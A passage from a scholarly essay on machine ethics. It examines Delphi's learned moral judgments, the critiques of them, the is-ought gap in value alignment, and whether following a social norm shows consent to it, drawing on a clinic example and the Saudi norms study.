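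The other repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written principles. It uses ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", and works in four steps:

1. The program rephrases the action and splits it into parts.
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on the original, the rephrasings and the parts, along with verdicts from the rules.
3. It marks pairs of verdicts that contradict each other.
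4. It searches for the best compromise between keeping verdicts and avoiding contradictions, then takes a majority vote among those it keeps. In the search, Delphi's verdicts on the whole action count three times as much as a rule's.

Delphi judged "achieve a greater good" positive and "mass genocide" negative, and the combined verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was negative. Delphi-Hybrid gained 3.7% in accuracy on difficult queries from the website and lost 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Answers on the Norm Bank are scored against its own labels, so a principle that corrected a prejudice shared by the annotators would count as an error. The website queries have a similar limitation, since the researchers treated the majority view of five annotators as correct.

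### Which moral outlook did Delphi learn?

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires to investigate whether its separate verdicts formed a general moral outlook. Its answers contained some inconsistencies, but they tended to mirror the moral principles associated with the demographic groups that had annotated the data.

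This result qualifies one of the main arguments for Delphi's design. Jiang and colleagues favour learning from examples partly because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values, although they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. Delphi acquired a recognisable outlook through the choice of annotators, even though nobody wrote a moral theory into it.

### The critique by Talat and colleagues

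Talat and colleagues argue that models of this kind are "unsafe at any accuracy", so better data or fewer embarrassing answers would not satisfy them.

The critics object in part to the short descriptions that Delphi works from, which often leave out who is acting and in what circumstances. Such details can change people's judgments. The critics cite an experiment in which participants chose differently when a dilemma appeared in virtual reality instead of as text. Delphi can take context into account, but only if the user supplies it. A description such as "telling a husband his wife's test result" leaves out whether she agreed, and a user who wants approval has a reason to leave it out.

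Short descriptions also mix different kinds of "should". Delphi answered "You shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant, although the first reflects a religious rule and the second is medical advice. It also called drinking soy milk bad for someone with a soy allergy. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing psychologists who see no clear line between morality and social convention. That justifies including manners, but not allergies, which involve neither morality nor convention.

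The critics also object to treating the average judgment as the correct one. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and the average often reflects the status quo. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. Views on slavery changed because people dissented from the majority view. A model trained before such a change would have repeated the earlier view and given dissenters no way to argue with it, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

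Their objection needs one qualification, because an average reflects the views of whoever took part, which may differ from the prevailing views of the wider society. In the clinic example, suppose a builder asks annotators whether the husband may hear the result first, and counts everyone who does not approve as answering "wrong". If all 1,000 residents answer, 45% approve and the model's most probable answer is "It's wrong". Now suppose 85% of the annotators are men, as are 85% of the people who wrote the local texts. Since 60% of men and 30% of women approve, the share that approves is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.555. The model's answer becomes "It's okay" although nobody has changed their mind, and users can't tell from the answer which group was asked.

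Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi turns a record of opinion into a set of moral instructions. Varied opinions improve a survey, which can report conflicting views without contradicting itself. But they lead to contradictions in a system that tells people what is right, because it cannot consistently endorse both sides. The change also obscures who is responsible for the model's verdicts. The workers judged particular cases and had no control over the new verdicts the model would produce, and the model itself cannot be held responsible.

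### Is Delphi descriptive?

Jiang and colleagues mainly defend Delphi as descriptive ethics, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right, whether or not those judgments are correct. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular participants' views "without necessarily endorsing the correctness" of them. This fits the model's training objective and accuracy score, which both reward agreement with annotators.

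It fits the answers less well, because "It's rude" is a normative claim that does not specify a population. A careful user could mentally add "according to most of the American workers asked", and the website's warning encouraged this, but another program that acts on the verdict does not. In later projects, members of the team and their collaborators used Delphi to keep agents in text-based games from harmful actions, to make chatbots safer, and to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story generator. In these uses, the system has adopted the learned norm, in the sense explained earlier, as a standard for what it does.

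The attempts to reduce bias are even harder to reconcile with a purely descriptive aim. If Delphi's only purpose were to report its annotators' views, a prejudiced answer that matched those views would be accurate and need no correction. But the researchers included the Social Bias Inference Corpus from the beginning to counter stereotypes, and later judged the model against a human-rights declaration and added training data on social justice. These decisions were sensible, but they rest on a view about which judgments a machine should not repeat. Delphi's design and use are therefore partly normative, even though its evidence is descriptive.

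In 2025 Jiang and colleagues also answered the charge that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, citing Talat and colleagues as an example of that view. Jiang's group points to research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. These similarities could help a machine learn that murder is wrong, but they are of little use for norms that are disputed among the people they govern, where the critics' demand for open debate matters most.

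### What changed by 2025

The *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system trained to predict "the moral judgements of US participants". It leaves out the relative questions and the Scruples data behind them. Jiang and colleagues state that the annotators were mainly educated, white and American, and that the model aligns less well with some other cultures, such as those of non-English-speaking countries. For example, Delphi correctly labels a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it labels eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

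Jiang and colleagues also changed their view of moral principles. In 2021, they dismissed attempts to apply ethical theories to complex situations as "arbitrary and simplistic". Talat and colleagues quoted that passage as a sign that computer scientists were ignoring other disciplines. The philosopher Regina Rini then joined the project, and the 2025 paper bases its approach on John Rawls's work. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments, since widely held beliefs can be unjust. Jiang and colleagues now accept that learning from crowds cannot remove prejudices the crowd shares, and they present Delphi as implementing only the part of Rawls's method that starts from cases.

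Delphi's developers still maintain that AI systems need explicit moral teaching, but they concede that the model "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They think theorists and society at large should debate whether a better system should ever advise people directly.

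## Does the fact that people hold a norm give a machine reason to follow it?

The evidence behind Delphi's answer "It's wrong" was that a group of mostly American workers had thought so. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that moral writers of his time took a similar step, from describing what is the case to writing about what ought to be, without explaining it. Stories, recorded behaviour and crowd judgments all supply facts about people, so a system that learns right and wrong from them has to take the same step.

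### The argument in steps

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applied Hume's point to machines that learn from people. For a custom like the one in the clinic's town, their argument runs as follows:

1. The data show that most people in a community follow a norm or approve of it.
2. This is a descriptive claim.
3. Descriptive premises alone cannot justify a normative conclusion.
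4. So the data alone do not justify the conclusion that a machine ought to follow the norm.
5. The conclusion does follow if we add a bridging premise, such as "machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values".
6. The bridging premise is itself a moral claim, so it needs a defence that the data cannot supply.

Kim and colleagues state the principle in step 3 in terms of grounding: if a set of premises fully grounds a normative conclusion, at least one of those premises is normative. They don't use entailment because a premise can entail a sentence that contains a moral clause without supporting that clause. For example, "few people tell the truth" entails "either some people are not truthful or lying is ethical", but it does not support the claim that lying is ethical.

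Most builders would probably accept this and rely on the bridging premise. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), call that premise "unacceptable on its face". Research finds that most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. The 2018 paper also argues that the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to share all the values they observe in others. A builder can keep bad conduct out of the data, but the machine's norms then rest on the builder's own principles, which the builder should state and defend.

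These objections defeat only the unrestricted premise. The examples of cheating and slavery don't refute a narrower one, such as "machines ought to follow harmless local customs". But someone then has to decide which customs are harmless, and people who dispute a norm often disagree about whether it is harmless.

### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a machine values. Mimetic alignment imitates human activity that bears on values, including preferences, survey answers, behaviour and what people say. Anchored alignment ties the machine's behaviour to things valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is. A hybrid approach combines an anchor with some imitation.

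Whether imitation goes well depends on whom the machine imitates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day because it had started repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks. A robotic wheelchair that learned by watching pedestrians picked up the useful habit of keeping to the right. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street.

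The wheelchair is classed as a hybrid because its designers chose a setting where people behaved well. This makes the boundary hard to draw, because two wheelchairs could learn from the same recordings and behave identically, yet only one would be a hybrid if only its designers had picked the recordings for ethical reasons. The distinction is more useful for asking what justifies a machine's norm than for sorting machines into types.

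An anchored machine still needs information about the norms people hold. In some places, drivers think it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. Elsewhere it is acceptable, because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Kim and colleagues would have a machine identify the local custom before testing a planned manoeuvre against its principles. The custom matters here because it affects whether the manoeuvre is safe, not because local opinion determines what is right.

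A norm can give a machine a reason to act if another value, such as safety, makes the norm relevant. The reason then depends more on shared expectations than on approval. If only half the drivers made room, pulling out would be dangerous even if most of them approved of making room. At the clinic, nine families in ten follow the husband-first custom, so a wife who hears her result first may face a quarrel at home. The assistant should consider that risk when deciding how and when to tell her, but the risk does not entitle her husband to the result.

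### Being right by luck

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a machine that learns morality purely from data has a problem even if the data are good and all its moral beliefs are true. Its beliefs depend entirely on its data, and bad data would have led it to believe the opposite just as readily. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. Olson calls a view about what ought to be done a "normative belief" if it rests only on empirical evidence, and "normative knowledge" if it rests correctly on first principles.

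Conventions are an exception. The only reason to wear a suit to a business meeting is that other people expect it, so there is no further truth about the rule for a machine to learn. Copying the local norm is the right method for such rules. It often doesn't work for contested norms, because people disagree about whether they are conventions at all. A husband may regard hearing the news first as good manners, while his wife regards it as a breach of her privacy.

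Olson proposes a test for luck, adapted from questionnaires in which psychologists ask children whether an act would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. The machine learns first from correctly labelled situations, then from a second set with reversed verdicts and spurious exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop. It should change its verdicts on conventions but not on harm.

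A machine that passed the test would be harder to corrupt, but its mistakes would also be harder to correct. If it had first learned that daughters must not inherit, and treated this as a moral truth, it would resist later evidence from people who reject the rule. The test assumes that whoever labelled the first set was right. Olson recognises a related problem with the moral axioms he would build into a machine, which may have no better reason to accept them than that its programmers chose them.

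Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn shows how a learner can acquire a norm thoroughly and still be wrong. Huck, a white boy from Missouri in the 1830s or 1840s, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach a free state, Huck's conscience troubles him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says "He's white". Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness.

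Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads Huck's decision about whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a conflict between sympathy and a "bad morality". All of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and against them he has only a feeling for his friend, which he cannot express as an argument. It does not occur to him that slavery might be wrong, or that helping Jim escape is not theft because nobody can own a person. A machine that had learned Missouri's norms as well as Huck had, but lacked his sympathy, would have reported Jim without hesitation.

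Adding sympathy to the machine would not reliably fix the problem. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck's upbringing also shaped his feelings. When Jim talks of rescuing his children from slavery, Huck feels for the stranger who owns them and shows no concern for the children. Near the end of the book, he and Tom Sawyer play a prank on Jim by hiding a piece of candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. A system that learned emotional reactions from Huck's society would probably also learn its prejudices.

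### Could evolution have misled everyone?

Olson's argument allows that some data may be good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider arguments that question all human moral data. To illustrate the reasoning, they imagine that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

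An evolutionary debunking argument claims that natural selection shaped our values and that natural selection does not track moral truth. If both claims are correct, our values lack justification, and so do the values of a machine that learns them faithfully. Some versions target every moral belief, while others target particular ones, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals or that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

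Dale and Saad say the standing of these arguments is "extremely controversial". Some philosophers reject them because similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs outside morality. The most sweeping versions are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up many of one's beliefs. But Dale and Saad say that even an unsound argument can matter if it reduces how confident people should be in a value.

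Anchored alignment does not avoid this problem. If selection favoured beliefs about fairness because they helped our ancestors cooperate, a builder who anchors a machine to fairness faces the same question as one who copies opinion polls. The narrower arguments could also affect who has standing. Dale and Saad suggest that a builder might leave out the preferences of people whose views rest on debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders. This would be risky when a norm is disputed, because each side could look for an evolutionary explanation of the other's opinion and use it to exclude them.

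### Can a test tell whether a machine is ethical?

LaCroix and Luccioni argued in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025) that builders cannot avoid these arguments by measuring how ethical a machine is. A benchmark scores a system's performance on a dataset, so it works only if the dataset contains correct answers. Researchers can score a machine by how often it agrees with people about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, but that score, like Delphi's accuracy figure, measures only agreement. Researchers who call it "ethical performance" are deriving an "ought" from an "is".

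According to LaCroix and Luccioni, a true ethics benchmark would also presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They argue that researchers cannot take realism for granted, not that it is false. They consider the objection that a vision system can learn to recognise pictures of unicorns although unicorns do not exist, so perhaps a benchmark could measure moral judgment without moral facts. They reply that the unicorn data are accurate because people agree on what a unicorn looks like, and that a test of social conventions would measure conventions rather than ethics. The analogy is even weaker for a contested norm, because people do not agree on the answer the dataset is supposed to contain.

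LaCroix and Luccioni's remaining argument applies even if moral realism is true. A machine can meet endlessly many situations, and no dataset covers the rare ones. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a machine in an unfamiliar moral situation can hurt someone. Tests can still be useful even if they miss rare cases, as tests of medical diagnosis do. A small set of questions could have caught Delphi's errors about genocide, although passing it would not have shown that Delphi was ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because researchers then have to state whose values a system matches.

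### Can people's judgments be evidence?

A defender of learned norms can accept all six steps and still use the data. Widely held moral judgments might be evidence of what is right without making it right, just as a doctor's opinion is evidence that a patient is ill without making the patient ill. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people "the data of ethics", comparable to observations in science. Michael and Susan Anderson relied on this idea when they trained a program on the judgments of professional ethicists.

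Kim and colleagues object that we cannot tell whether ethicists' judgments are reliable unless we already know which principles are valid, in which case we would not need the ethicists. They add that ethicists disagree with one another and that their intuitions differ little from other people's. The first objection sets too high a standard, because we cannot check eyesight without relying on some form of perception either. We check it by comparing observations made at different times and by different people, which works because careful observers mostly agree. For the same reason, the evidential reply is most convincing for widely shared judgments, such as the judgment that murder is wrong.

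A version of Bayes' rule shows what happens when people disagree. If *E* is a piece of evidence about a norm, then

odds that the norm is right, given *E* = odds beforehand × *P*(*E* | right) / *P*(*E* | wrong)

This formula depends on whether people would have judged differently if the norm had been wrong, not on the size of the majority. Suppose a man at the clinic approves of the husband-first custom with probability 0.6 whether it is right or wrong, because it favours him. The ratio is then 1, so even the approval of 300 such men is no evidence that the custom is right. According to debunking arguments, the same problem applies to everyone, because natural selection would have given us our values whether or not they were true.

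Suppose that a woman approves with probability 0.6 if the custom is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Each approval doubles the odds that it is right, and each failure to approve multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. With 150 women approving and 350 not, the odds would shrink by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. No ballot can justify such certainty, and the calculation reaches it only by treating the 500 women's judgments as independent, although the women grew up with the same stories and have talked to one another.

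Disagreement therefore weakens the evidential reply but does not defeat it. Objections from people burdened by a norm can be informative, because those people know what the burdens are. They may also be biased, as people are when they object to a fair tax. A machine could reasonably become less confident in a norm because of such objections, but it would need a view about who judges reliably, which it cannot get from the vote tally.

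### Starting from judgments and revising them

Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for letting principles and judgments about cases correct each other until they fit. This process does not require an outside check. Bennett similarly proposes testing principles against sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who saw a soldier choke in a gas attack and could no longer accept that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle. In his view, someone who saw terrible things while fighting for the Allies in the Second World War should not have become a pacifist because of them.

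A person who reasons this way does not derive "ought" from "is", because she starts with moral judgments that she accepts. A machine starts with a record of judgments that other people accept, so it still needs a bridging premise. The modest premise that people's judgments are a reasonable starting point, open to revision, is enough. This is easier to defend than the premise Kim and colleagues attack. The alternative, writing down principles, also starts from somebody's judgments.

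The method can make progress on a contested norm. Suppose nearly everyone in the clinic's town agrees that a man should hear his own test result before his wife does. The principle "patients hear first" fits that judgment, and the custom of telling a woman's husband first becomes an exception that needs a reason. Supporters might answer that a husband can break bad news gently, but a wife can do that for her husband too. Unlike a vote count, this argument gives the 350 women who do not approve of the custom a reason they can offer its supporters.

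However, a supporter can restore consistency with a different principle that fits both customs, that the head of the household hears all medical news first. The dissenters will reject this principle, and they can be consistent too. Reflective equilibrium is therefore still a way to examine a disputed norm, but people who start from different judgments may reach different conclusions, and the method does not determine which of them a machine should follow.

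### Which side's norms are the culture's?

A relativist rejects the demand for any standard outside the culture. If "wrong" means roughly "wrong by our norms", the bridging premise needs no separate moral defence for a machine that serves one society. Luck is no longer a problem either, because all of morality works like the rule about business suits. Debunking arguments also become much weaker. Dale and Saad note that nobody tries to debunk etiquette, because our attitudes determine what is polite.

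They show that some related views remain vulnerable. Suppose moral truth depends on what people would accept after fully informed reflection. Someone who now believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after learning why humans evolved to hold it. The belief would then be false by that person's own standard, and a machine that copied it would copy an error.

Contested norms raise a more basic difficulty for the relativist, who has to say what "our norms" are. Bennett describes Huck's rural Missouri as a place where slavery faced no critical pressure, but Clarke disputes this. Missouri bordered the free state of Illinois, abolitionists crossed the river to hand out pamphlets, and Huck knows that people may despise him as an abolitionist for helping Jim. Even defenders of slavery disagreed about whether an owner could separate a family. Calling slavery the norm of Huck's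 culture also treats the enslaved people who lived in Missouri as if they were not part of that culture. Jim is one of them, and his plan to free his children shows that he rejects the law that makes them property.

The same problem arises at the clinic, where four plausible ways to identify the culture's norm give conflicting answers.

| How to identify the culture's norm | Is husband-first the norm? |
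|---|---|
| What most families do | Yes (90% follow it) |
| What most residents approve of | No (45% approve) |
| What most men approve of | Yes (60% approve) |
| What most women approve of | No (30% approve) |

Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, argues that a system which learns only from facts has no grounds for deciding whose views count. A vote would not help, since someone would first have to decide who votes. A relativist could instead say that the custom is right for the 450 residents who approve of it and not for the other 550. But the assistant has one result and must tell somebody first, so relativism can describe such a dispute accurately without settling what the machine should do.

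Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, proposes that theorists look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than for the true moral principles. This aim also needs a defence, because fairness is itself a moral value, but both sides of a dispute can appeal to fairness. The clinic could, for example, let each patient choose who hears first, so that a wife could keep the custom or refuse it. A man who believes that the custom binds every wife might still call this unfair, and some wives might name their husbands only to avoid a quarrel.

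## When does compliance with a norm show consent to it?

A woman who asks the clinic to tell her husband first may want him to soften bad news for her, or she may dread what he will say if she hears it before he does. The assistant's log records the same request in either case, so a developer who treats it as agreement with the norm is assuming that people accept the norms they follow. Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, found this assumption in much of the research on social robots, machines designed to respond to people as another person would. They object that people often follow norms because others expect it, and they describe seven problems for a robot that does what is expected.

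### Seven troubles with robots that follow norms

The choice of norms can cause problems. A receptionist robot with western European manners might ask every visitor to uncover their face, which would offend a Muslim woman who wears a face veil. Coggins and Steinert call this norm bias. A robot that ignores any command containing a swear word is paternalistic, because it holds adults to a standard that someone else chose for their own good. Letting users vote on the norms can produce a tyranny of the majority. If 51% choose a norm, the robot behaves badly in the eyes of the other 49%. The majority can also choose an unjust norm, just as most white Americans would once have voted for racial segregation.

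Conduct can also differ from what people want. Under pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each thinks the others support it. People may also keep following a norm out of habit after deciding that it is unfair, taking what the sociologist Allan Johnson calls a path of least resistance. Coggins and Steinert imagine a company whose staff sincerely believe in equal treatment but listen less carefully to female managers. If these people helped design robots, they might recommend a male voice for giving orders and a female voice for helping.

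A robot may keep following a norm after the community has dropped it. Robots may also change norms for the worse. Some researchers report that people who get used to giving voice assistants blunt commands start to speak the same way to other people.

Coggins and Steinert infer these troubles from research on human groups rather than from trials with robots, and they don't want engineers to give up on the idea. Pluralistic ignorance and outdated norms are the most serious for a machine that learns from people's behavior, because it could copy a community's behavior perfectly and still learn a rule that most members would like to drop.

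### Why people support norms they reject

The Oregon landlords described earlier made this kind of error when they underestimated one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a similar error among American college students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but believed their classmates were comfortable with it. Bicchieri describes parents who dislike hitting their children but do it because they fear looking weak or uncaring, although most parents around them dislike it too.

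A machine can make this worse. Each time the clinic's assistant calls a husband first, the neighbours see another sign that everyone accepts the custom, and a woman who dislikes it has a little more reason to think she is alone and keep quiet.

The economist Timur Kuran studied the individual's part in this process in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He calls what a person would express without social pressure a private preference. As quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, he defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". This can happen without pluralistic ignorance. For example, a dictator's subjects may all praise him in public while knowing that their neighbours hate him too. Pluralistic ignorance can also arise without anyone lying, if people never discuss the subject.

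Kuran used the idea that people hide their real preferences to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised even those who took part. In the online magazine Persuasion, he extended the point to the Russian and Iranian revolutions and to Brexit. Observers might have foreseen these events if they had known what people really wanted.

Compliance with a custom can collapse unexpectedly even when nobody's opinion of it has changed. Suppose ten neighbours privately reject a custom, and each will openly refuse it once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first neighbour refuses at once, but nobody else will refuse until at least two others have, so nine out of ten keep complying. If one of the thresholds of 2 drops to 1, that neighbour joins the first, two refusals are enough to bring in a third, and the rest follow one at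 a time until all ten have refused. Compliance falls from 90% to zero because one person became slightly more willing to refuse.

A machine trained just before a norm disappears will have learned the old norm. Retraining it on recent material, as Coggins and Steinert suggest, helps only after people have started to act differently. They also note that the early signs of change are hard to read. An office worker who came in wearing a T-shirt twenty years ago might have been breaking the dress code or helping to end it, and observers could not tell which until others followed. A machine that waits for more evidence helps to keep the old norm in place, but one that reacts immediately may copy someone who was only breaking the rules. Children's stories, which some researchers use to teach norms to agents, can also preserve ideas about parenting that parents gave up ten years ago.

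Coggins and Steinert recommend focus groups in which people say whether they truly endorse a norm. This seems a doubtful remedy for pluralistic ignorance, because people who hide their views from their neighbours have the same reason to hide them in a focus group with them, unless they can answer anonymously.

### What Saudi men thought about women working

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) used anonymous answers to measure such an error, then corrected it to see what people would do. The study took place in Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15% of women had jobs in 2017 and husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives worked.

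In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh for a survey, in groups of about 30. The men in each group lived in the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the others. They answered questions on their phones, with every other chair turned around so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen. 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and the best guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated support in their own group.

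Next, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
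| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support for women working | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in actual employment is small enough to be due to chance. The later results are also weaker evidence than the sign-ups, because they rely on husbands' answers by phone and the researchers could use answers from only 381 of the 500. Still, the sign-ups fit the explanation that mistaken beliefs had held men back. The information raised the sign-up rate from 21.4% to 33.5% among men who had not overestimated support, and hardly changed it among those who had. However, the sample was too small to establish that the two groups really responded differently.

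Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether the men had claimed to support women's work because it sounded modern. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, they gave some men a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, not which ones. Others received the same list with women's work added. The difference between the average counts gives the share who support women's work, without revealing any individual's view. This method, called a list experiment, gave 80% support, against 82% when the researchers asked directly.

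This was less clearly pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, in which a majority believes it is a minority. The average guess in the hotel, 63%, was too low but still above half. Only the later guesses about the neighbourhood, at 43.9% among men who had received no information, put supporters in the minority. Silence seems to have contributed to the error. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and their guesses were much less accurate than those of men who discussed it often.

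About 8% of the men's wives were working outside the home at the time of the hotel sessions. A system that learned only from behavior could easily have concluded that husbands in Riyadh opposed such work, although nearly nine in ten approved of it.

Hidden support only partly explains the low figure. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, asked 477 students at a Saudi university similar questions. These students also underestimated support for women working outside the home. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and on that question the students did not underestimate support for working mothers. Showing them the true level of support for women's work had no clear effect on their own job expectations, and it led male students to guess that more of their peers thought a working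 mother was bad for a small child. In a study by Aloud and Al-Rashood, by contrast, female students in Saudi Arabia expected to work more after learning how many of their female peers expected to work. People may therefore believe both that women should be allowed to work and that mothers should stay at home, and a single measure of "support" would miss one of these beliefs.

The hotel experiment surveyed husbands because they usually made the decision, so it measured approval among the people who enforced the norm rather than the women it restricted. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls. Among women who first learned that 82% of young married men supported women's work, the share was 15 percentage points higher. So for some women, the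 choice to work from home depended on what they believed men thought, which makes it poor evidence of what they themselves wanted.

Similar errors are common elsewhere. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, drew on a survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries and found that people underestimated support for women's freedom to work in every country, by 20.6 percentage points on average. But people in the most gender-equal countries overestimated how many women think employers should give women priority for leadership jobs. A builder therefore cannot correct for these errors by assuming that people are always more liberal than they appear.

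### Can going along count as consent?

A machine could know everyone's private opinion of a norm and still not know whether they had consented to it, because approval is an attitude and consent is an act. A tenant may think a rent is too high and still agree to pay it. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people can also consent without saying anything. In his view, anyone who enjoys the benefits of a country, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its government.

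Staying in a country can express consent to its government only if leaving is a real option. David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about leaving. To say that he consents by staying is like saying that a man on a ship "freely consents to the dominion of the master", although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

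The objection is stronger for social norms than for governments. A peasant who manages to emigrate escapes his king, but a woman who moves to the next town may find the same custom there. She would also have to leave her family, and nobody asked her about the custom.

Hume's argument does not rule out tacit consent altogether. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979) gives the example of a chairman who announces a new time for a board meeting, asks for objections, and hears none. The silence counts as agreement because the board members know he is asking, have time to speak, can object easily, and will not suffer badly if they do. Few social norms meet these conditions, since nobody announces a norm or sets aside a time for objections.

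A machine can sometimes create conditions in which a single decision can indicate consent. If the clinic's assistant asks a woman in private whom it should tell first, explains that she may choose anyone, and keeps her answer confidential, then "my husband" is fairly good evidence of consent. The same answer is much weaker evidence if he is standing beside her. Even the private answer covers only her own result. It does not show that she consents to the custom for other women, or that she could choose someone else without consequences if her husband found out.

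### Authentic norms and their limits

In the 1990s, the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee developed a test for a community's norms. Their theory gives local custom a good deal of authority, although Donaldson later co-wrote the argument against mimetic alignment discussed in the previous section. In *Ties That Bind* (1999), they argue that people who know how little abstract theory can settle would leave communities "moral free space" to make their own rules. Members must consent to these rules and be able to speak against them (voice) and leave the community (exit). The rules must also respect hypernorms, principles so fundamental that people can use them to judge all other norms.

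A norm is "authentic" for a community in a given kind of situation if

1. most members approve of complying with it,
2. most members disapprove of breaking it, and
3. well over half of those who face the situation comply.

An authentic norm is "legitimate", and so binding on members, only if it is also compatible with hypernorms. Suppose the traders in a market all accept that a handshake closes a deal. A newcomer who backs out after shaking hands has done wrong there, even if traders in the next market wait for a signature. But if the traders all accepted the sale of human beings, that norm would still not be legitimate, because it conflicts with a hypernorm.

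This test requires more than compliance. The husband-first custom meets the third condition, because 90% of families follow it, but it fails the first, because only 45% of residents approve of it. The result, however, depends on who counts as the community. Among men, 60% approve, so a builder who counted only the town's men would find that the custom meets both conditions.

Voice and exit are also matters of degree. A trader can move to another market with some trouble, but leaving may be much harder for a wife who depends on her husband for her home and income. Donaldson and Dunfee developed their theory for business, where people can often change employers. Hume's objection arises again when a machine applies their theory to a family or a village.

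To identify the hypernorms that are supposed to protect people in such places, Donaldson and Dunfee look for convergence among religions, philosophies, laws and international declarations. Those sources can support a ban on slavery or torture, but they are less helpful on whether a wife has a right to hear her own diagnosis first. Many religious and legal traditions gave husbands authority over their wives, and women had little part in writing those traditions.

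### Who gives the official account of a culture?

The philosopher Uma Narayan develops this last problem in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). People who criticise the treatment of women in India often hear that they have adopted Western ideas. Narayan answers that her feminism began at home, before she had heard the word, when she listened to her mother complain about life with her in-laws. Her mother also taught her to be quiet and obedient. Both the rule of obedience and her mother's complaints were part of the culture, but people who speak of "Indian tradition" usually mean only the rule.

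Uma Narayan argues that people with power decide which changes count as a loss of culture. Her 1998 article cites Olayinka Koso-Thomas's work on female genital cutting in Sierra Leone. Families had dropped most of the long training and ceremony that once accompanied the cutting because they lacked the time and money, yet they still defended the cutting itself as a tradition they had to preserve. A machine that learned the culture from such defences would learn which parts the defenders wanted to keep.

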